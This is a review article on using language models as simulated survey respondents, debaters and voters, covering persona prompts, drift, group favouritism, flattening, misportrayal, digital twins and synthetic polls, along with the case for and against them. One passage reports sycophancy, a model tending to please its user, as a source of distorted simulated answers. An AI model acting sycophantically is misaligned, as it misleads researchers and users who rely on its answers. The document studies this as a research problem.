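# Bias in language-model simulations of debates and social groups: the evidence and the problems of measuring it

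## How a language model is made to stand in for a person

Researchers use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to simulate people. They give the model a description of someone, such as a Republican van driver from Ohio, and it answers survey questions or argues about politics as that person might. Social scientists hope to try out hypotheses this way faster and more cheaply than with human volunteers, and pollsters and political campaigns are interested for much the same reason. Whether the simulated people resemble real ones is disputed. Much of the dispute is about bias, a word this literature uses for several different faults, and some is about whether the tests for bias are any good.

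The description of the person is a *persona*. One copy of a model playing one persona in a simulation is an *agent*.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one.

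Developers build these models in two stages. They first train the model only to continue text, using an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This produces a *base model*. Given the first half of an angry letter to a newspaper, it will write a second half that is also angry. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good responses, and usually on people's judgements of which response is better. This produces an *instruction-tuned* model (some papers write "post-trained"), which treats its input as a request and responds as a helpful assistant. The chatbots that the public uses are all instruction-tuned.

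Researchers give personas to base models and instruction-tuned models in different ways. With a base model, they write the opening of an interview and let the model continue it. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used an opening in which one exchange established, for example, that the participant was a Democrat, and an interviewer then asked a question. They simply instructed the instruction-tuned models to simulate such a participant. An instruction-tuned model already has the character of an assistant when it takes on the persona. Grief-Albert and colleagues suspect that this combination of characters makes the answers less varied, but they acknowledge that the extra training may instead reduce variety in all of the model's output.

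Their experiment used 59 questions on the economy from a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and three models, each in its base and instruction-tuned versions. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the human and simulated shares for each answer. It ranges from zero (identical shares) to one (no overlap). One of the models was Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When Olmo played respondents one at a time, a task Grief-Albert and colleagues call emulation, the average error was 0.427 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.274 for the base version. Giving every answer an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the respondents, would have produced an error of 0.271. When the researchers instead asked Olmo what percentage of the group would choose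 each answer, a task they call estimation, the error fell to 0.185 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.223 for the base version.

This helps with a result that otherwise looks contradictory. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human opinions and choices, and found that above about 10 billion parameters the instruction-tuned versions generally beat the base ones. However, they asked the instruction-tuned models for percentages, which is estimation, and read the base models' answers off the probabilities of the next token. Nobody was role-playing one respondent at a time. Their score compares a model's error with that of the equal-shares guess:

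$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Here P is the human distribution of answers, Q is the model's, and U is a guess that gives every answer an equal share. If people split 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question and the model predicts 60 to 40, the model's error is 0.10, the guess's error is 0.20, and S is 50. (In practice the benchmark averages the denominator over a whole dataset, because it would be zero for a question on which people split evenly.) The best model scored 40.8. It was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Instruction tuning raised scores on questions where most people agree and lowered them on questions that divide people, which are the kind political simulations mostly deal with.

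### The simulated survey

The simplest use of a persona is to put a question to it. A made-up prompt for an instruction-tuned model might read:

> You are a 58-year-old Republican from Ohio. You drive a delivery van, own your house and go to church most Sundays. How big a problem is illegal immigration in the United States today: a very big problem, a moderately big problem, a small problem, or no problem at all? Choose one.

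The model answers, and the researcher moves on to the next persona. The answers from a few thousand personas, matched to the population by age, party and region, form a *silicon sample*, a term from the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues. The researcher tabulates it like any poll, first for everybody (the *topline*) and then by party, age or income.

A *digital twin* is a persona that a researcher builds from one real person's answers or interview to predict that person, whereas the Ohio van driver represents nobody in particular. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used this method, though not the term, in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They surveyed 391 people in Britain and wrote a persona for each one from that person's demographic details, personality answers, familiarity with the topic and initial opinion. Each agent read the same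 online comments as its human counterpart and then gave an opinion.

Twins are harder to get right than silicon samples because they have to match particular people. In a sample, errors can cancel. If one simulated voter is too hostile to a policy and another is too friendly, the overall result can still be right. Of the six models that Pohl and colleagues compared in their main test, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average gap between simulated and human opinions, about 0.01 points on a five-point scale. But its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points, the second largest of the six. It could therefore be accurate enough for a pollster, but not for someone who wants to know how a particular person would react.

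### The simulated debate

In a debate the agents hear from one another, so each prompt has to carry more. Another invented example:

> You are Karen Ellis, 44, a Democrat and a school nurse in Oregon. You believe gun violence is one of the country's most serious problems. You are debating it with Dale, a Republican. Dale has argued that the press exaggerates the danger, and you have told him about the lockdown drills at your school. He has just answered that drills frighten children more than they protect them. Write your next reply.

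After the model writes Karen's reply, the program adds it to the record of the argument and includes the updated record in Dale's prompt. An agent's only memory of itself and the argument is the text of its prompt, which the model reads afresh for each reply.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) describe a version of this loop in detail in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They first had the model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The instructions fixed each party's view on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, so the experimenters knew each agent's intended starting views. The program chose the first speaker at random, and the agents then took turns. Before the debate and after each full round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem under debate from 0 to 10. These ratings never entered the conversation record,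 so no agent could see another's ratings or its own earlier ones, and the ratings could not influence the debate.

Taubenfeld and colleagues generated replies at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the wording vary, and ratings at 0, which removes random choice from the answer. They ran each set-up 40 times with different personas and averaged the ratings taken at the same point in the debate. *Drift* is a movement of these averages away from the assigned opinion.

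Some of the debates had a third participant, whose whole persona was the sentence "You are an American." Because this agent had no assigned party, its answers indicate the model's *default position*, the opinion it expresses when it isn't given a partisan one. The answers may depend on the wording, and "American" has associations of its own, but they provide a reference point, and the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues reported was toward it.

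Simulations of social media use a similar design with more agents. In the typical version that Pohl and colleagues describe, agents post messages, read their neighbours' messages, update their opinions and post again, for several rounds. Here the updated opinion does affect the next message, so an error in one round can carry over into the next.

### Real people in arbitrary groups

In many simulations, researchers assign an agent to a party, a nation or a religion, then observe how it treats its own group (the *ingroup*) and others (*outgroups*). Judging the results requires knowing how people treat these groups, which social psychologists have long studied in experiments.

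An older account, which Tajfel and Turner trace to the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, held that groups turn hostile when their interests really conflict, as when two teams compete for one prize. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, wanted to find the minimum conditions under which groups discriminate. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016), Tajfel and his collaborators planned to start from groups with almost no defining features and add features one by one until discrimination appeared, but it appeared at the first step.

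Tajfel, Billig and Bundy, with Claude Flament, published the experiments in 1971. Teenagers guessed how many dots were on a screen or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each of them which group they belonged to, supposedly based on these answers but actually at random. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other participants, identified only by code number and group, and could give none to themselves.

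The interesting choices set one goal against another. In Otten's example, a participant can give 12 points to an ingroup member and 11 to an outgroup member, or 11 and 9. The second option gives the ingroup member one point less but widens the ingroup's lead from one point to two. Tajfel and colleagues found that the wish for the largest possible lead had the clearest effect on the allocations, even when it meant giving up other advantages. Fairness also strongly influenced the teenagers' choices.

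Tajfel and Turner (1979) built social identity theory on these results in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. They define a person's social identity as the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, and their groups carry good or bad associations. How good a group looks depends on which other group it is compared with. People therefore look for comparisons that favour their own group, and create a difference where there was none. In the experiments, the groups could differ only in money.

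Tajfel and Turner considered the possibility that participants favoured their own group because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. They replied that very few participants had guessed the hypothesis, and that those few did not always act on it. They also asked why a mere hint should set off competition so easily, when participants could just as well have shared equally or worked together to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. The first reply is stronger, because the second leaves open whether a widely shared expectation about how groups behave partly explains the favouritism.

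Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, judge the minimal group effect relatively reliable. They describe a study by Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, that found it in every country tested, though its strength varied. Otten reports that people in minimal groups favour their own when handing out rewards but mostly stop doing so when handing out punishments, though Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues find the evidence for that difference mixed. The distinction matters for simulations because favouring one's own side and wishing harm on the other are separate behaviours, and an agent may show one without the other.

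### Three things called bias

If a study reports that a model's portrayal of the Ohio van driver is biased, it may mean that his opinions shift toward the model's default position. He starts out calling illegal immigration a very big problem and ends up sounding like the agent told only to be an American. To show this, a researcher needs to know the assigned opinion and the default, but doesn't need human data.

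Bias may instead mean *group favouritism*. The van driver describes Republicans more warmly than Democrats, or gives them more money. The test compares how two groups are treated, and it can find favouritism whatever the model's own politics are. Social identity theory explains such favouritism in people by their need for self-esteem. A model could produce the same pattern without that need, because it learned from text by people who favour their own groups.

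The claim may instead be that the model misrepresents what Republicans think. Supporting this claim requires a *human baseline*, data from real people under comparable conditions. Two such errors are *flattening*, where simulated members of a group agree with one another more than real members do, and *exaggeration*, where simulated groups differ more than the real ones do. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared six groups, among them Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The instruction-tuned models made the differences between groups about twice as large as in the human data, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

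These faults can occur together, and one can cause another. If Republican agents drift toward a default that most Republicans reject, they also misrepresent Republicans. But evidence for one fault doesn't establish the others, and fixing one can make another worse.

Group favouritism raises a further difficulty, because real people show it and an accurate simulation has to reproduce it. If Democrats and Republicans in a survey rate each other at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 (an invented figure), then agents who answer 50 are wrong, and so are agents who answer 5. A company that runs a public chatbot has good reason to prefer the answer of 50, but that answer is of no use to a political scientist studying partisan hostility.

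In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". They classified these sentences, and similar ones that people had written on the web, as positive, neutral or negative. In the human text, the odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 69% higher after "They are". Pooled across models, the figures were 93% and 115%. Instruction-tuned models generally showed less favoritism toward the ingroup and less hostility toward the outgroup, and the drop in hostility was statistically significant in comparisons between models of the same size. Any reduction in these biases improves a chatbot, but it makes a simulation of the people who wrote the web text more accurate only until the model reaches the human level.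 Further reductions make the simulation less accurate.

A finding that agents favour their own party does not show whether the simulation is accurate unless we also know how much the people being simulated favour theirs, which depends on who they are. Otten cites an experiment with minimal groups in which Americans favoured the ingroup more than Japanese participants did. An agent with the American level of favouritism would be about right for an American persona but too partisan for a Japanese one.

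## The case for using simulated people

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed using the bias in language models, which researchers usually treat as a fault to remove. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from the writing of conservatives as well as liberals. They argued that it therefore held many biases, each matching a real group, and that with the right persona it would answer with that group's views, including its prejudices. This is the strong form of the case for simulated people. Supporters of the modest form make no such claim about what a model contains, but they think simulations can already help with pilot studies and predictions if someone checks the results against real people.

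### One model, many groups

The strong form depends on a property that Argyle and colleagues call *algorithmic fidelity*: how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups. They set four minimum criteria:

1. Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. Readers can infer from an answer the main features of the person described in the prompt.
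3. The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. Opinions, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

They asked for repeated evidence across many measures and groups but named no numerical thresholds. They did not claim that a model could simulate a particular individual.

People who write on the web are not a fair sample of voters, and silicon sampling was their answer to that problem. It starts from an identity:

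$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

V is a vote and B is a backstory, meaning the description in the prompt. The first term on the right is how people with a given backstory vote, and the second is how common such people are. Silicon sampling takes the first term from the model and the second from a representative survey. Suppose that 30% of young people and 60% of older people vote Republican, and that the young wrote 80% of the training text but cast half the votes. Weighting the two groups by their share of the text would give an estimate of 36% Republican, and weighting them by their share of the votes would correct it to 45%. This would not fix an error in the model's estimate of how either group votes.

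Argyle and colleagues ran three tests, giving GPT-3 a first-person backstory for each real respondent. The first test used a survey that had asked Americans for four words describing each party. One simulated strong Republican described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers showed the simulated and human lists to 2,873 people, who thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

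The second test used the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, for 2012, 2016 and 2020. The backstories gave race, gender, age, party, ideology, churchgoing and a few other details. The researchers measured the probability that GPT-3 would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name, and counted the more likely name as the vote. This matched the vote the respondent reported 85% of the time in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020, even though GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

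That result is less impressive because the backstory already contained the respondent's party and ideology. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, whose votes are easy to guess, and between 53% and 62% for pure independents. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict, since they care and know least about politics. That's fair, but a campaign can predict how strong Republicans will vote without a simulation. The simulated vote shares were also inaccurate. For 2020, GPT-3 gave Trump 47.2%, compared with 41.2% among the respondents. Argyle and colleagues describe the overall bias as mild, but in a two-candidate race a six-point error in one candidate's share makes a twelve-point error in the margin.

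In the third test, GPT-3 predicted one survey answer from a respondent's eleven others, and the researchers compared how strongly each pair of answers was related in the human and simulated data. The strength of these relationships, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by an average of only 0.026, though overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such an average.

Argyle and colleagues concluded that once researchers have established a model's fidelity on a topic, they can use the model before collecting human data, or without collecting any. Their first test cost $29 in model fees.

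Others soon tried the same with experiments. In 2023 Aher and colleagues introduced Turing experiments, in which a model plays a series of participants in a study. They ran four, in behavioural economics, psycholinguistics, social psychology and collective intelligence. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, a later comparison of survey-prediction methods, larger models often behaved more like people, but Aher and colleagues warned that the models' training text might have included the original studies. Also in 2023, the economist John Horton reproduced findings from behavioural economics with simulated participants, which he nicknamed *homo silicus*.

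### Pilot studies and their obstacles

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a modest case for simulated participants in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Human participants are expensive and hard to sample representatively, and they can decline to take part. Some studies are impossible with them, such as asking how people would have reacted to a different past, or testing a large policy before anyone adopts it. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for exploratory work, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false leads.

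A researcher with forty versions of a health message could simulate responses to all of them and test the best five on people. If one of the five doesn't work, the human test will show it. It is harder to catch a good message that the simulation wrongly ranked thirtieth, because nobody will test it on people.

Anthis and colleagues themselves name five obstacles. The first is a lack of *diversity*. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one below the opponent. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while models almost always picked 19 or 20.

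The second is *bias*, which here means misrepresenting particular groups. As with group favouritism, removing stereotypes from a model may make it less accurate. If it assumes that half of chief executives are women, it will be wrong about American business, where men ran about 90% of the largest companies in 2024. A model that assumes most American pharmacists are men is also wrong, since 60% are women.

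The next obstacle is *sycophancy*, a tendency to please the user that comes partly from how developers train assistants. It may explain why GPT-4 showed more trust in other players than people do, and even more when told to trust them. *Alienness* means that a model can produce humanlike answers through processes unlike a person's. In simulated personality tests, the broad patterns look right, but answers to individual questions don't, and the traits correlate far more strongly than they do in people. The last obstacle is *generalisation*. Researchers have mostly tested simulations on well-known questions put to well-studied populations, but simulations are most useful where no human data exist.

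They call all five problems tractable. They propose specific remedies for the first three, such as richer prompts, or asking the model to predict a group's answers as an expert would instead of playing its members. The second remedy is consistent with what Grief-Albert and colleagues found when they asked instruction-tuned models for percentages. For alienness and generalisation, part of their advice is to wait for better models and better tools for examining their internal workings.

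In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of check needed to test the modest case. Survey designers can include only a limited number of questions, so they want to know in advance which ones will be informative. The researchers built 1,271 agents from people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, giving each agent one person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 new questions from the 2026 survey. The researchers registered its predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

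The study compared the simulated and human rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The simulation ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (0.71) and very well by the difference between city and county residents (0.88). It failed to rank them by how much people's answers varied (0.31) or by the difference between conservatives and liberals (0.08), which is the comparison political researchers would most want. The political result was poor partly because most of the questions concerned matters like local shops and open windows, on which conservatives and liberals barely differ, and two random halves of the human sample agreed on that ranking at only 0.35.

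Researchers can also use simulated answers to supplement a human sample instead of to screen questions for it. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when statistical methods for combining simulated and human answers make estimates more precise.

### Agents built from interviews

The best evidence on individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Park and colleagues first simulated the participants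 with GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Each agent's prompt contained one participant's interview, survey answers, both, or only demographic details. The researchers removed the questions they were testing, along with 27 others that overlapped with the interview.

When the participants answered the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers to the 150 questions used in the scoring, so Park and colleagues judge the agents against this figure rather than 100%. The last column shows the relative accuracy, which is each accuracy divided by 79.5.

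| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The equivalent figure for interviews in the earlier version, which Anthis and colleagues cite, was 85%. Such ratios can be misleading because giving everybody the most common answer, which takes no knowledge of individuals, still scores 75%. From that baseline, the best agents covered about two thirds of the distance to the rate at which people repeat their own answers (13.5 points out of 20.2). A model can also exceed that rate. If someone gives the same answer nine times out of ten, at random, they will agree with their earlier self 82% of the time, but a model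 that always predicts their usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

In the third row of the table, demographic details added only about one point to the score for the most common answer, even with a leading model of 2026. This doesn't refute Argyle and colleagues, who claimed fidelity only for groups. But it does mean we can learn very little about any actual van driver in Ohio from a persona like the Ohio van driver.

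Some of the interview-based agents' success came from looking up answers in the transcripts. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcript contains the answer to about one scored question in ten and provides a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Results were weaker when the agents had to predict behaviour from what people said. In the economic games, agents given interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody.

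Park and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. For political ideology, the gap was 7.9 percentage points with demographic details, 6.9 with interviews alone, and 5.2 with interviews and survey answers combined. The drop from 7.9 to 6.9 could be due to chance. The participants' own consistency also varied by 5.2 points across ideologies, so the gap that remains with the combined method may come from the people rather than the model. The racial gap ranged from 1.8 points with demographic details to 3.6 with interviews alone. Anthis and colleagues had credited the interviews in the earlier version of the study with narrowing such disparities. In the newer results, the narrowing on ideology depends on having survey answers in the prompt.

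These agents make sense when researchers want to ask the same people many further questions. They can't replace the people they imitate, since each agent requires a two-hour interview with a real person, and the participants received $60 each. After the first analyses, three of the researchers, including Joon Sung Park, founded Simile, which sells such simulations. A fourth, Robb Willer, holds equity in Simile, and a fifth co-founded a similar company.

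### Predicting the results of experiments

Simulated people don't have to be as accurate in an experiment as in a poll, because an experiment measures the difference between two conditions. If simulated Republicans' support for a policy is ten points too high both with and without a persuasive message, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one result from the other.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested GPT-4's predictions on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated the responses of representative samples of Americans to each version of the material, and the difference between versions was the predicted effect. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar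 and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The published article describes the accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. GPT-4 remained accurate on studies that nobody had published or posted before the end of its training data, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The correlation was lower on 15 megastudies, which are large trials that test many interventions at once, but it was also lower for pooled expert forecasts.

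GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, reports in a commentary on the article that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This hardly matters for choosing between two messages, but it matters a great deal for deciding how many people to recruit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who expects an effect twice its real size will recruit a quarter of the participants required. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, even the best-informed agents typically overstated effects by a factor of 4.9. In one of those experiments, agents given only demographic details showed a significant effect where people showed none.

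Simulations are also weaker at predicting how responses differ between groups. Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments, and it recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated interviewing. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when a message moves Democrats but not Republicans. Campaigns pay for research largely to find such cases. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with 78% accuracy, but had most trouble with studies of ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

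Bickley also notes that averaging GPT-4's forecasts with human ones beat using either alone. This is good evidence for the modest form, since it suggests that the model and the experts make partly different mistakes.

### Flaws in the human alternative

Advocates of simulation can also point out that real surveys are often poor. Many cheap polls are *opt-in*, meaning that people sign up through advertisements or email lists and collect rewards for answering. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. Four trap questions asked whether they used Fizzypress (an invented social network), had received money in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare class of icebreaker. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one, and 10% claimed to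 have been to the space station.

Removing these respondents helped only partly. The share who said yes to at least ten of fifteen other questions fell from 7% to 1%, but 7% of the remaining respondents still gave irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-written answers to an open question. Screening also made the sample overestimate Democratic support in the 2024 election slightly more, because the bogus respondents it removed had tended to say they voted for the winner, Trump. The traps caught people who described themselves as Hispanic or under 30 especially often, and Mercer thinks many of them were also lying about their ethnicity or age. Cheap polls are therefore least reliable for some of the smaller groups for which simulation looks most attractive.

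This lowers the standard that a simulation has to meet, but only when the alternative is one of the cheapest polls. Mercer says that polls which recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents, and Pew's own test of synthetic surveys had unfavorable results. Bad human data also harm simulations. Agents built from an opt-in poll may include some based on bogus respondents, and a researcher who uses the same poll as the human baseline could judge an accurate simulation to be wrong.

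### Simulated voters in 2026

According to an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, language models attract pollsters because they can ask a model about topics nobody has discussed on social media, generate more answers for groups too small to poll, and ask follow-up questions immediately. Campaigns already search social media for reactions to the news, but they can only see what people have already posted.

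The polling company Ipsos used simulated voters during Britain's 2024 general election. Eileen Irvin of Ipsos told Research Live's *A new lens* that the company was particularly interested in undecided voters in close constituencies. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that after reading local candidates' statements, four in five of the personas switched to a candidate from a party they hadn't previously preferred, while summaries of the debates had little effect. Without a comparison with real undecided voters who read the same statements, nobody can tell whether local politics sways voters this much or the model is too easily persuaded. Ipsos recommends the personas mainly for early creative work and for making descriptions of voter groups more vivid.

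Political parties have a similar use in mind for simulated focus groups. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes direct applications as still emerging and offers parties rules for when to use them. It rules out simulation if a party wants to learn how voters form opinions by talking to one another, because agents tend to agree too readily, lose their personas and drown out minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages or look for weaknesses in a plan, the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be and how closely the agents are based on data about real voters. Generic personas are enough for internal brainstorming. For the most serious decisions, a simulation can suggest what to test, but the answer has to come from real people. Claudio Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), gave whether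 to join an alliance as an example of a decision too risky to base on simulated voters.

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that groups of real people have problems too. A few loud participants can dominate a group of six to ten, others hide unpopular views, and the people with time to attend are often retired, studying or short of work. Party factions already leak or quote findings selectively. Simulation could make that worse, since a strategist who dislikes one result can easily run the group again until they get one they prefer.

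Forecasting elections is a more ambitious use. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with about 330,000 agents that called 47 of 51 contests correctly (the states and Washington, D.C.). In all four misses, it gave Harris a state that Trump won. The researchers ran the simulation after the election. Assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have got 45 right.

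The 2026 midterms allowed a fairer test because no model could have learned the results in training. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examined whether silicon samples could replace pre-election polls. Greenwood (2026) accepted that synthetic respondents might make some useful predictions in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, which the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* published on election day. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic and real polls in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls taken on the same day. However, 14 races is a small sample, and Verasight sells surveys of real people.

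## The case against letting models speak for people

Synthetic polls of the 2026 Senate races had larger errors than real polls, and a better model might close that gap. Critics also argue that models learn about groups largely from outsiders, that taking part in research is valuable in itself, that people mistake fluent answers for accurate ones, and that a simulation can only be checked by collecting the data from real people that it was meant to replace. Better models would weaken only some of these objections.

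### Text about a group and text by its members

Language models learn from text that seldom states which social groups its writer belongs to. A woman who complains online about her landlord usually has no reason to mention that she is a woman. When a text does refer to "a blind person" or "an Asian man", the writer may well be someone outside that group. A persona prompt names a group in the same way, so the model may answer with an outsider's idea of that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, call this *misportrayal* and tested for it with 3,200 human participants.

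The researchers chose 16 identities covering race, gender, age, disability and the four combinations of Black or White with man or woman. In July and August 2023 they told GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, to answer questions from the perspective of each identity. Members of each group answered the same questions, and so did outsiders imitating a member. The researchers collected 100 free-text answers per group and question from each model, from the members and from the outsiders. One question was about what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Two were about political opinions, on topics where that kind of identity makes the most difference. Three called for judgements, such as whether a message was offensive.

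Wang and colleagues then measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of the members or those of the imitators. Two of their six measures compared words and word pairs, and two compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text. The other two used a five-point rating of each answer, for example of how hard it made life in America seem. Applying the six measures to four models gave 24 comparisons for the first question and 48 for the two political ones.

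On life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of the 24 comparisons when playing a White person, 18 when playing someone with impaired vision and 16 when playing a non-binary person. On politics, they were significantly closer to the imitators in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The judgement tasks showed no such effect, since identity made little difference to the answers. In one of the clearest cases, GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision and dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

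This is good evidence of misportrayal for a handful of the 16 identities. Wang and colleagues suspect that models misportray groups that outsiders mention more often than members do, such as white people, who seldom remark on their own race. If that's right, models may misportray Republicans and Democrats less, because they often state their party when they argue about politics, though their opponents write about them too. The tests didn't include political parties.

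The study also found that all four models flattened groups, giving more uniform answers than real members did on nearly every measure of variety. A set of 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five ratings. That comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers while people rated their own, but the measures based on the text itself don't have this problem. Non-binary personas often complained about people ignoring their pronouns, a uniform response that missed participants such as one who used both "he" and "they".

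Wang and colleagues blame flattening on a training method that favours likely text, and they expect flattening to persist in newer models trained the same way. Their evidence for flattening is stronger than their explanation of it. In its basic form, this training penalises a model for giving a common view either too much or too little probability, so a model that learned perfectly would reproduce the whole spread of opinion. All four models had also received some form of instruction tuning, which may be the real cause.

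They tried three remedies. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real Black men and women, though not in every model, and it helped less with White people. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers more varied, but even at 1.4, where it wrote gibberish, they reached the human level only on the measure of unusual wording. For designers who use identities only to collect a wide range of reactions, the third remedy was to build personas from details such as pets and favourite meals, which produced at least as wide a range without mentioning race or gender.

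The best reply to the outsider argument is to give the model text by the person it is simulating. Park and colleagues put two-hour interviews into their prompts, and Wang and colleagues list interview transcripts among the alternatives to demographic labels. Wang and colleagues also make no claim about models trained on text that records who wrote it. The argument is therefore strong against one-line personas and much weaker against digital twins, though someone has to interview members of the group first.

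### The value of taking part

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals (13 papers and three commercial products) for replacing human participants with AI. The promised benefits were speed (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protection of participants from harm (six). Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously but object that participants contribute more than data, which would remain true however accurate the substitutes became.

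Agnew and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein, a theorist of public planning, who held that real participation gives people without power a share of it. A participant can withhold an answer, withdraw, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist. When an agent takes her place, she loses these powers and the developers gain control. Some proposals would simulate women and racial minorities in particular, to make up for their absence from research. Agnew and colleagues find this ironic because it leaves the same people out again.

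One reply is that many studies of real people also give participants little power. Someone paid a dollar to complete a ten-minute poll has no say in its questions or in how the results are used, and Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise such shallow participation. If a simulation replaces a poll like this, people lose less than critics suggest. If the alternative is no research at all, they may lose nothing. The objection is stronger when a simulation replaces a consultation in which people could have changed the plan.

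Agnew and colleagues describe conditions that might make substitution more acceptable. Participants would help set the project's aims, check whether their substitutes presented their concerns fairly, and have ways to object and seek redress. Some communities might prefer to give up their role, but a fair process would have to ask them.

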